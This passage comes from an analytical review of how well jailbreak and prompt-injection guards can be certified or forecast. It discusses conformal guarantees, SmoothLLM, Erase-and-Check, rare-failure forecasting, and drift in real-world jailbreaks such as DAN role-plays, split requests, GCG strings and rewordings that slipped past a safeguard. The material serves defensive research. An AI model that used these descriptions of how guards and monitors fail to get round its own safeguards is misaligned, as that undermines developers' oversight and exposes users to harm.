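In the simpler of their two procedures, called CPS, a language model first writes 20 candidate prompts. The researchers run each candidate on a separate set of labelled attacks and calculate an upper bound on the share it misses. They use the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact version of the reasoning behind the $3/n$ rule. For a candidate that misses none of $m$ attacks, the bound is

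$$1-\beta^{1/m}$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted probability of error. Twenty candidates have twenty chances to get lucky, so each one gets only a twentieth of the total error probability. If the total is 10%, then $\beta$ is 0.5%. A candidate with no misses then needs 51 attacks to show that its missed-attack rate is below 10%, and 528 to show that it is below 1%. Among the candidates that pass, the procedure picks the one that lets through the most benign inputs.

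The other procedure, CRISP, also rewrites the prompts in response to their errors. It limits how much information from the certification data the search can use, because otherwise the search could produce a prompt that does well only on those attacks.

This guarantee is somewhat stronger than Conf-Guard's. With 90% probability over the draw of the labelled data, the chosen prompt's true missed-attack rate is within the limit. Conf-Guard's guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so a lucky set can make up for an unlucky one.

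The experiments set loose limits on the missed-attack rate, at 10%, 20% and 30%. The attacks were mainly prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or message that a model reads, along with attempts to extract confidential information. Every prompt that either procedure certified stayed within its limit on fresh test data. Strict limits had drawbacks here too. On one benchmark, with GPT-4o mini as the guard and a limit of 10%, CRISP's prompt missed only 2% of attacks but blocked 42% of benign inputs. With a limit of 30%, it missed 20% of attacks and blocked 14% of benign inputs. CPS could not certify any prompt in four of the twelve prompt-injection settings.

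The fresh test data came from the same datasets as the certification data, and the proof assumes independent draws from one distribution. Jawad and colleagues write that a change in the attack mix, the users or the underlying model can invalidate the certificate, and that the certificate does not cover adaptive attackers.

The researchers also tested one stronger attacker, who could submit up to 100 queries for each attack and needed only one to get through. CRISP's strictest prompt missed at most 7% of these attacks, while a prompt from a standard optimiser with no limit on risk missed 80% after 40 queries. This is encouraging for the strictest prompt on that benchmark, but the researchers call the test a diagnostic and say that the guarantee does not cover it.

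### When the mix of attacks changes

A certificate can fail even if no attack is new. Suppose a guard misses 1% of role-play attacks and 40% of attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking questions. If 95% of attacks are role-plays, the guard misses

$$0.95\times 1\%+0.05\times 40\%=2.95\%$$

and passes comfortably against a limit of 5%. If the mix moves to 60% role-plays and 40% split requests, it misses

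$$0.60\times 1\%+0.40\times 40\%=16.6\%$$

The guard and the two kinds of attack are the same, and only the frequency of each kind has changed. A shift smaller than the one to 40% would also break the limit, because the missed-attack rate passes 5% once split requests make up a little over 10% of attacks.

The original sample would give little warning. In a set of 200 attacks, about ten would be split requests, and the guard would miss perhaps four of them, too few to make the overall result look bad. A developer could certify each kind of attack separately, and those figures would still hold if the mix changed, but they would not cover a third kind of attack that nobody had thought of.

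Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much a conformal guarantee can lose when the cases are not exchangeable. Coverage is the probability that the guarantee holds for the next case, and the coverage gap is how far it falls below the promised level. They prove that

$$\text{coverage gap}\ \leq\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_{\text{TV}}(Z,Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

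$Z$ is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped. The weights $w_i$, between 0 and 1, set how much each past case counts, and the developer must fix them in advance. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the cases are exchangeable, a swap does not change the distribution of the sequence, so every distance is 0 and the full guarantee holds.

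If the cases are independent, each distance in the formula is at most $2d-d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the old case's distribution and the new one's. In the example, the share of split requests rises from 5% to 40%, so $d$ is 0.35 and $2d-d^2$ is about 0.58. With 199 equally weighted conversations, a 95% guarantee could fall by up to 57 percentage points. The developer can then promise to stop only about 38% of attacks, although the guard in the example would still stop 83.4%. The guarantee is this low because it must also hold for a guard that misses every attack of the kind that became more common.

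Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version of the bound, which uses only the distance between scores. This matters for jailbreaks because new slang and new role-play characters can make this month's prompts easy to tell apart from last month's. The distance between the raw texts may then be close to 1, which would make a bound based on it useless. If the guard's scores don't depend on those details, they may hardly change, and the guarantee still holds.

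When attacks drift gradually, the developer can give older cases less weight, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applies the same idea to the broader family of methods that includes Conf-Guard. If the cases are in fact exchangeable, the weights do not reduce the guaranteed coverage.

Giving recent conversations more weight reduces the amount of usable data. If the developer counts each conversation 10% less than the one after it, the weights add up to no more than 9, however many conversations there are. That is too low for a 95% target, so the guard has to halt everything. Recalibrating on recent attacks, which a later section covers, has the same trade-off.

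To use the bound as a forecast, the developer also needs to know $d$, the distance between past and future attacks. The developer can assume a value and see what follows, as in the example, but can't determine $d$ from the calibration set alone.

The guarantee may fail even if the distribution of requests stays the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested language models on multiple-choice questions. Their conformal method kept every answer the model gave enough probability, with the threshold set so that the kept answers included the correct one 90% of the time. When they added a made-up conversation in which other AI systems all gave the same wrong answer to each question, that rate fell to 74%.

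When the researchers combined four models into one system and attacked only the 10% of questions on which it was least confident, coverage on those questions dropped from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage dropped only from 90% to 86%, so a developer who monitored the average might not have noticed much. Hu and Su point out that the usual corrections for a changed input distribution don't help, because the questions haven't changed.

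These were quiz questions, not jailbreaks, but a guard has the same weakness. The guarantee can fail if attackers learn how to change the score, even if the attackers and their harmful requests stay the same from one month to the next.

### Guarantees about the form of an attack

Another family of defences offers guarantees that don't depend on how common each attack is. A certificate puts an upper bound on the worst-case risk over an allowed set $A(x)$, including attacks that nobody has tried. Testing can't provide such a bound, but to prove one, the developer has to define the set narrowly enough.

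In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed that randomly changing 10% of the characters in the strings GCG appends to harmful requests could cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes $N$ copies of each prompt, randomly changes some characters in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. If more than half of the responses are jailbroken, it returns one of those. Otherwise it returns a safe one.

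The certificate assumes that an attack is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the appended string stops working exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The chance that the defence as a whole returns a safe response is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, an $\alpha$ of 80% gives a 99.4% chance of blocking the attack, and an $\alpha$ of 30% gives only 15%. The vote amplifies the tendency of the individual copies, so the result depends mostly on $\alpha$, which in turn depends on $k$. If SmoothLLM replaces 20 characters at random in a 200-character prompt whose last 100 characters are the attack string, about ten of the changes will land in the string. If $k$ is 5, a copy fails to jailbreak the model over 99% of the time. If $k$ is 15, it fails less than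 2% of the time, and if $k$ is 21, it never fails.

Robey and colleagues describe $k$-instability as a simplifying assumption. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces its sharp cutoff with a probability based on how fragile attack strings are in practice. This is more believable, but it requires estimating fragility from a collection of attacks, which brings back part of the population problem.

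*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced Erase-and-Check, which has a simpler guarantee. It deletes up to $d$ tokens (words or parts of words) from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the defence treats the prompt as harmful. Suppose someone asks the restaurant chatbot "What is in the sauce?" and adds 20 tokens of gibberish. If $d$ is at least 20, one of the shortened versions is the original question. The defence therefore catches the attack whenever the filter would flag the original question, whatever the gibberish is and however the attacker found it.

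This guarantee does not depend on the distribution of attack methods, $Q$, but it does depend on the distribution of requests, $D$, because its detection rate is the filter's average rate on plain harmful prompts. A filter that catches 99% of the requests in one dataset may catch a smaller share of the harmful requests people actually make. A larger $d$ also makes the defence slower and causes more false alarms, since every extra version is another chance for the filter to flag a harmless prompt.

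Neither certificate covers the play about the retiring chef. The play doesn't end in gibberish, and deleting its last 20 tokens leaves most of it intact. Swapping a few letters doesn't change the request.

Certificates can cover changes anywhere in the text, but only tiny ones. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certified a safety detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens per prompt. The average was 6.41 for a different detector, with replacements allowed only in a region at the end. No attack within those limits can succeed, which is far more than any test can show. But a user who rewrites a request as a story changes many more than two tokens.

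Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, checked what happens when attacks do not have the assumed form. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit and Discord. The prompts were mostly role-plays, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios in fluent English. The researchers ran them on six models with downloadable weights, with and without several defences. Besides SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, these included a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable. The attack success rates were:

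| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 11.5% |

On average, neither certified defence made much difference. Before looking at the results, the researchers had predicted how each defence would behave if its assumption failed. For Erase-and-Check, they predicted that erasing more text would not help, and the average success rate was the same whether the defence erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

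Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe, citing a rise from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. This conclusion is less convincing than the rest of the audit. Gemma went from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, but a filter can only block prompts, so it shouldn't create jailbreaks on a model that had refused all 100. Random variation between runs, or errors by the judge, can evidently move a result by several points. The change for Phi-4 is larger, with a p-value of about 0.03, but it is the largest increase among 30 comparisons and the researchers did not adjust for that.

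The audit used ordinary jailbreaks that anyone could copy from the internet, and they fell outside the guarantees even though the attackers didn't know about the defences or try to get around them. This doesn't refute either theorem, since both apply only to attacks of the assumed form. It also doesn't show how often the defences would fail in use, because the team chose prompts that lacked that form.

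The same study also tested a monitor for whole conversations, which used a classical stopping rule to add up evidence of harm turn by turn. Statisticians have proved that this rule detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms, provided that the evidence tends to rise once an attack begins. The attacks split a harmful request over four polite turns, and the evidence hardly rose. The monitor raised an alarm on 12% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks and on 15% of the conversations in which no jailbreak succeeded. Some of the alarms in the second group may have been justified, since those conversations could include failed attacks.

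Conf-Guard's theorem holds even if the evidence does not rise. If a developer calibrated the guard on conversations like these, it would meet a 95% target for further conversations of the same kind, even with a score this poor. But if the score were equally bad at recognising harmless conversations, the guard would have to end about 95% of the harmless ones too.

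## Can harm in deployment be forecast from a sample of queries?

Some forecasts of harm start from queries instead of attacks. A query is anything a user sends to a model, whether or not it is a jailbreak. A developer with an existing product may have millions of them, but the sample is usually far smaller than the traffic it represents. If one query in ten million reliably gets a harmful answer, a test of 100,000 queries will almost certainly include no such query, while a service that handles a billion queries a day will receive about a hundred of them daily.

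### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a test that produced none. They measure a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the harmful behaviour. If two queries both get a refusal, an ordinary pass-or-fail test can't tell whether their elicitation probabilities are one in a hundred or one in a billion.

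The researchers found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample tends to grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger. Here is an invented example for the restaurant chatbot and its secret recipe:

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one gets the recipe | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
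| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries halves the number of zeros in the odds that the riskiest query gets the recipe, for example from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The chatbot has probably never leaked the recipe in testing, but if the pattern continues, the riskiest of 100,000 queries will get it one time in ten.

In general, the method converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries with a score above $\psi$, the method assumes that for high scores

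$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the score of the riskiest of $n$ queries, they set $S(\psi)=1/n$ and solve for $\psi=-(\log n+b)/a$. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. The researchers assume the Gumbel family, whose tail produces the straight line. The theory doesn't guarantee that they picked the right family, or that a sample of 1,000 is large enough to show the tail.

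The researchers tested the method by having a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They then divided the queries into small evaluation sets and large simulated deployments. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was about 50-fold (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some misses must have been far larger. In many of those, the forecast and the true value were probably both negligible, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

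Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same answer. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled real responses and searched them for a telltale keyword. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which a later query succeeded more than half the time but no evaluation query had.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got worse results with the same method on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast for 2,050 prompts, made from 250, was about 60 times too low. An offensive first word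 is a crude measure of harm, but these errors show that the line the method extrapolates doesn't always stay straight.

One reason a forecast may fail is that the sample lacks a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model has to guard a password and 0.32% of the prompts contain GCG strings optimised against that model. A sample of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The line fitted to the sample then describes only the milder prompts.

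### Chance in the output and chance in the queries

Harm in deployment depends partly on chance, both in which queries users send and in how the model answers them. A developer can estimate how often the model answers a particular query harmfully by running that query many times, but this doesn't show how often users will send dangerous queries.

The two models described earlier both have an average success rate of 1%, but one is equally weak on every request, while the other fails every time on 1% of requests and never on the rest. If 100 users each send one random request, either model has a 63% chance of giving at least one harmful answer. A developer could estimate the first model's risk by repeating any one request a few hundred times. For the second model, the developer would have to try many different requests, and the risk would depend on which requests people actually make.

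In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) focused on models' outputs, putting 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models with downloadable weights. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely response, a judge found harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random responses per request, the judge found at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Some of these may be false alarms, since each extra response gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

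Collecting 10,000 responses per query is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered a copy of the model to make it refuse less often, drew $k$ responses $o_1,\dots,o_k$ from the copy, and corrected for the alteration:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{original}}(o_i\mid x)}{p_{\text{altered}}(o_i\mid x)}\,h(o_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the judge marks the response as harmful and 0 otherwise. If a harmful response is 1,000 times as likely from the altered copy as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a response. 500 responses can then be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

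Small changes in wording could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without asking it to write jailbreaks. Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the rewrite "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", the estimate was 19%. This was the most harmful of the 25 rewrites, so it exaggerates the typical effect. Still, a forecast evidently needs a sample of the wordings people use as well as what they ask for.

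### The worst of *n* future queries

Angell and colleagues also forecast whether any of $n$ future queries will have an elicitation probability above a threshold $\tau$. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of queries at or below the threshold. If the queries are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that all $n$ stay at or below it is $F(\tau)^n$, so

$$P\Big(\max_{1\le i\le n}p(x_i)>\tau\Big)=1-F(\tau)^n$$

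Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds one with an elicitation probability above 10%. The estimate of $F(10\%)$ is then 0.999. For a pilot with 100 queries, the chance of receiving at least one query this dangerous is

$$1-0.999^{100}\approx 9.5\%$$

and for a release with 10,000 queries it is

$$1-0.999^{10{,}000}> 99.99\%$$

These are the chances that a dangerous query arrives. If the query's elicitation probability is just above 10%, a user who sends it once still has about a 90% chance of getting a harmless answer.

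Finding a single dangerous query in the sample is also weak evidence of how common such queries are. The 95% confidence interval for their share runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, so the chance of receiving at least one among 10,000 queries could be anywhere from 22% to almost 100%.

The researchers estimate $F(\tau)$ by counting the tested queries at or below the threshold. Unlike the straight line of Jones and colleagues, this method assumes nothing about the shape of the tail, but it can't forecast a query worse than the worst one in the sample. If none of the 1,000 queries exceeds 10%, the formula gives zero chance that any query will exceed 10% in a deployment of any size, even though, by the $3/n$ rule, up to 0.3% of queries could.

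Angell and colleagues tested the formula on the 7,725 rewrites, using a random 30% to forecast the worst query among the other 70%. The forecasts were close to the actual results at several thresholds.

### Do past queries represent future ones?

A random split of one dataset can't answer this, because it mixes the "past" and "future" queries. Each request in the test had 25 rewrites, and the chance that all 25 landed in the larger part is $0.7^{25}$, about one in 7,500. The evaluation set therefore almost certainly contained close variants of nearly every query whose risk was being forecast. Even without the rewrites, shuffling makes the two parts exchangeable, so the test would come out just as well if users changed their behaviour completely every month, as long as the researchers shuffled the months together before splitting the data.

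A harder test is to forecast results for one kind of query from another kind, or for later queries from earlier ones. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast results for the other prompt families in the password game from the mildest family alone, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

Jones and colleagues drew their evaluation and deployment queries from the same model with the same instructions, and describe the simulated attackers as non-adaptive. They hope past queries will represent future ones for many risks, but acknowledge that attackers may adjust their queries to the model and that users may find new uses for it. A small public trial before release would make the sample more realistic, though they note it wouldn't account for later changes.

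OpenAI has tested whether past conversations can be used to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a newer one write the next response. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lies about using tools, and compared them with the rates after the newer model's release. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but made those for earlier models retrospectively. The data covered about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

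To find out how much of the forecast error came from changes in the queries, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from before and after its release. The change in queries alone would have caused at most about a 2.5-fold error in any category. The largest overall error was 21-fold and came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product.

This is fairly good evidence that past queries can represent future ones over a few months, at least for common misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor worked about as well overall. The simulation did better than that assumption in eight of the eleven categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

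The result is much weaker evidence about serious jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The sample also left out business accounts, temporary chats, API traffic, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. Someone planning a serious attack might well use one of those channels or opt out of training.

Forecasts were less accurate with older data, missing by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent traffic. Misbehaviour rates also varied during a single model's life, often by more than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was updating the models' instructions at the same time.

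Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to live traffic. The developer could track the highest elicitation probability so far to see how close the model had come to failing, and keep refitting the line to forecast how long the deployment could continue at low risk. This should help if queries change gradually, as user jailbreaks sometimes do, but it can't give much warning of a new jailbreak that works the first time someone uses it.

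Even a tiny change in the queries can make a forecast of the riskiest one badly wrong. Suppose a new jailbreak that always works makes up one query in 100,000. The total variation distance between the old and new query distributions is at most 0.00001, so a conformal guarantee would barely weaken. But among a million queries, there is an over 99.99% chance that at least one uses the new jailbreak. Schwarzer and Niekum prove more generally that two distributions can be extremely close by common measures and still have very different maxima if the deployment is large enough. A developer who checks that this month's queries look like last month's can therefore still badly misjudge the riskiest one.

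### When someone searches for the query that fails

The formula for the worst of $n$ queries treats them as random draws, but an attacker can choose each query based on the previous response. Suppose a string of characters gets past the safeguards every time but appears in only one in $10^{15}$ ordinary queries. The forecast chance of seeing it in a billion queries is then one in a million. That may be correct for ordinary users, but someone running a search algorithm might find the string in an afternoon.

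Developers can run such searches too, but Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to matter in use, or miss common ones because it tests the wrong inputs. It also doesn't show how often a failure will occur. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes how to recover this frequency by testing failure-prone inputs more often, then weighting the results to match a stated input distribution. This is importance sampling again, applied to the inputs, and it works only if the tester knows each input's probability under that distribution.

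Researchers can always construct a prompt distribution that they know exactly. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated prompts from a precisely defined random process and estimated how often they led to extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates for a given model varied substantially with the process used, so they treat each probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together, and say that it does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Estimating that frequency for a determined attacker would require a distribution that describes how the attacker searches, for how long, and how each refusal changes the next attempt.

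## Do the jailbreaks and misuse seen in real use change over time?

Records of real attackers could supply some of what these forecasts lack. Researchers have collected jailbreaks from forums, chat logs and webpages, and AI companies publish reports on users they have banned for misuse. These records suggest that exact prompts and popular attack methods can change within months, while the harmful requests behind them change more slowly. But most records cover about a year or less, and all of them leave out many attackers, so some of the apparent change may come from how the data were collected.

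### The jailbreaks people shared in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied jailbreaks that users had written and posted online. The title comes from DAN, a rule-free character that users asked ChatGPT to play. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, several websites and two public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way.

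They sorted the jailbreaks into 131 clusters of similar prompts, which they call "communities". Their program linked two prompts if few enough character edits would turn one into the other, then looked for clusters of linked prompts. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters lasted an average of 42 days. Of eleven larger clusters they examined more closely, eight lasted over 200 days. People were still posting prompts from some of these larger clusters when data collection ended, so those clusters may have lasted longer than the data shows.

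A list of jailbreaks saved in early 2023 would have included some that were still circulating that autumn, but it would have missed later ones. The cluster around the original DAN prompt appeared on January 8 and disappeared after October, perhaps because OpenAI kept training its models to resist it. The two newest large clusters appeared in late May and mid-August.

Attack methods seem to change faster when one divides them more finely, because more of the newer clusters then count as new methods. For example, DAN is among the main keywords of at least four of the eleven large clusters. One could count these as four methods or as four versions of one method, asking the model to play a character without rules.

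Of the 803 accounts in the study that posted jailbreaks, 79% posted only one. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days, and the most prolific shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days. Apparently, most contributors leave after posting once, while a few stay and refine their prompts.

Where people shared jailbreaks also changed. Reddit and Discord accounted for most of the prompts until August 2023, but from September over 75% came from websites such as FlowGPT, where users publish and search for prompts. On average, a cluster reached websites 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord, so a sample taken only from websites would have been about three weeks out of date.

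Rewording a jailbreak usually matters less than changing its method, but Shen and colleagues found an exception. They tested 55 jailbreaks against the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on November 6, 2023, and 71% of them now succeeded less than 10% of the time. They suspected an undisclosed safeguard. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. The safeguard seems to have recognised particular wording, so a test with the original prompts would have found little more than half the success rate of the reworded ones.

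### How quickly a detector goes out of date

The detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of data gives a more direct measure of drift. Its misses rose about 27-fold over the next nine months, from 0.2% to 5.5%, but it still recognised 94.5% of jailbreaks in the last month without any newer training data. That rate would meet a developer's promise to catch 90% of jailbreaks, but not a promise to catch 99%. The drift was also gradual enough that weekly retraining almost eliminated the rise in misses.

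The result depends on how the researchers dated each jailbreak. Their simulation of daily use, with roughly 3,000 prompts, used 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, and they estimated the votes for the days in between. They ignored a jailbreak's votes before the day its votes peaked and treated that day as its first appearance.

This rule can make old jailbreaks look new. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, when it listed 79 jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues, who describe the site as active into 2024, used 76 from the whole year. If few jailbreaks were added after May, then some of the "new" ones in the autumn were months old and had peaked late. The training data for a detector built on real traffic from early 2023 might already have included them, in which case the simulation exaggerates the drift.

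The other 900 or so jailbreaks have real dates, so they don't have this problem. Most come from the dataset Shen's team released, so the two studies aren't independent. The published decay figures combine these jailbreaks with the simulated ones.

The choice of jailbreaks could bias the result in the other direction. Piet and colleagues included only human-written jailbreaks that fit in one message and are universal, meaning they work for many harmful requests. They believe most jailbreaks in real use are universal, but their own sorting makes this doubtful. They discarded 1,036 prompts from Shen's data as single-purpose role-plays, mostly long stories meant to produce explicit content, and kept fewer universal jailbreaks than that. Single-purpose jailbreaks may well change faster, since each is tied to a particular story.

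The dataset is therefore evidence about attack methods and exact prompts, but not about harmful requests or attackers, because the researchers mostly assigned or assumed those.

### Why users can look stable while their attacks change

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gathered 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets and analysed a sample of about 104,000. They measured complexity by message length, vocabulary variety, reading difficulty and how much the text could be compressed, among other things. For trends over time, they used WildChat, the only dataset of the six with dates over a long enough period.

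They found that the complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, but the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. They attribute the improvement to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Based on this evidence, they reject the common view that attackers and defenders are in an arms race, and suggest that the limits of human ingenuity hold attackers back.

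Their measure of change is Cliff's delta, which compares random messages from two periods:

$$\delta = P(\text{later}>\text{earlier})-P(\text{later}<\text{earlier})$$

The effect size is 0 if neither period tends to have higher values, and $-1$ if every later value is lower. For the chatbot's toxicity in June 2023 it was $-0.217$, which means that, leaving ties aside, a later reply was less toxic than an earlier one about 61% of the time. Creo and colleagues treat anything between $-0.15$ and $0.15$ as negligible, which includes the average change in user complexity, $-0.025$.

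The evidence that user toxicity is stable is weaker. The average change was $-0.04$, but the standard deviation was 0.18, so some individual changes were almost certainly larger than the study's threshold. The changes went in both directions and roughly cancelled out.

Even a perfectly flat average would be compatible with the drift that Piet and colleagues found. In this example, people try to get the sauce recipe from the restaurant chatbot with either the play about the retiring chef or the forged note from a manager, and both kinds of prompt are 200 words long:

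| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that use the play (50% succeed) | 80% | 20% |
| Share of attempts that use the note (10% succeed) | 20% | 80% |
| Average length | 200 words | 200 words |
| Average success rate | 42% | 18% |

The average length is the same in both months, and the two kinds of prompt could also have the same vocabulary range and reading difficulty. But most attackers have changed their method, and the success rate has fallen by more than half. A detector trained to look for chefs and apprentices would miss many more attacks in June.

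In general, if $A$ and $B$ are the attacks in two periods and $T$ is any summary of an attack, such as its length, then

$$d_{\text{TV}}(T(A),T(B))\ \leq\ d_{\text{TV}}(A,B)$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance from the discussion of conformal guarantees. In the example, the distance between the lengths is 0 and the distance between the attacks is 0.6. A change in a summary proves that the attacks have changed, but a summary that stays the same doesn't prove that they haven't. Creo and colleagues used many summaries, which makes a large hidden change less likely, but none of their measures identifies the attack method.

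The two studies also looked at very different users. The jailbreaks in JailbreaksOverTime come mainly from a website devoted to them, while WildChat covers anyone who used a particular public chatbot. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks in about 19,700 WildChat prompts, or roughly 0.3%. They checked by hand only the prompts that had led a test model to give a toxic answer, so the true number is probably higher. Still, if universal jailbreaks are this rare in WildChat, all of them could change from one month to the next without visibly changing an average over all users.

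A more serious problem is that Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak as any conversation that produces harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, whatever the user intended. In practice, a program scored both the user and the chatbot for toxicity. If both scored above 0.5, the conversation counted as a successful jailbreak, and if only the user did, it counted as a failed one. By this rule, about 5% of the 2.2 million conversations were successful or failed jailbreaks.

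The rule would misclassify most of the attacks discussed so far. The play about the retiring chef contains no toxic language, so it would count as a normal conversation even if the chatbot gave away the recipe. A polite request for malware would also count as normal. If a customer swore at the chatbot over a late delivery and got a polite apology, the exchange would count as a failed jailbreak. Toxicity is a poor substitute for intent, though the researchers point out that intent is hard to measure in chat logs.

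Creo and colleagues in effect compared toxic conversations with non-toxic ones, which undermines their main finding that jailbreaks are no more complex than ordinary conversations. There is little reason to expect people to use more complex language when they are being rude or explicit. Shen and colleagues studied prompts that users themselves called jailbreaks, which were on average 1.5 times as long as other prompts and grew longer over the year. Creo and colleagues found only a small difference in length, and their largest differences in complexity were between two years of the same hacking event.

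Their results are more useful as evidence about the general population of users. In WildChat, users' messages didn't become noticeably ruder or more elaborate, which suggests that neither the users nor the broad kinds of requests they made changed much. The fall in the chatbot's toxicity also shows that the success rate of attacks can change solely because the model changes.

### What banned users wanted

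Toxicity scores are a crude guide to what people want from a model. AI companies have better information, because they investigate accounts before banning them. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, and recorded 13,873 instances of 482 techniques.

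These "techniques" are steps in a cyberattack, such as writing malware or stealing passwords, so in this report's terms they are harmful requests rather than attack methods.

The requests changed little. The most common techniques and their frequencies were similar in both halves of the year, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in each half. About two thirds of the accounts used it to write malware. Requests shifted modestly toward later stages of an attack. Attempts to find user accounts inside an already breached network rose by 8.9%, while phishing, a common way to break in, fell by 8.6%.

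The risk scores changed much more. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

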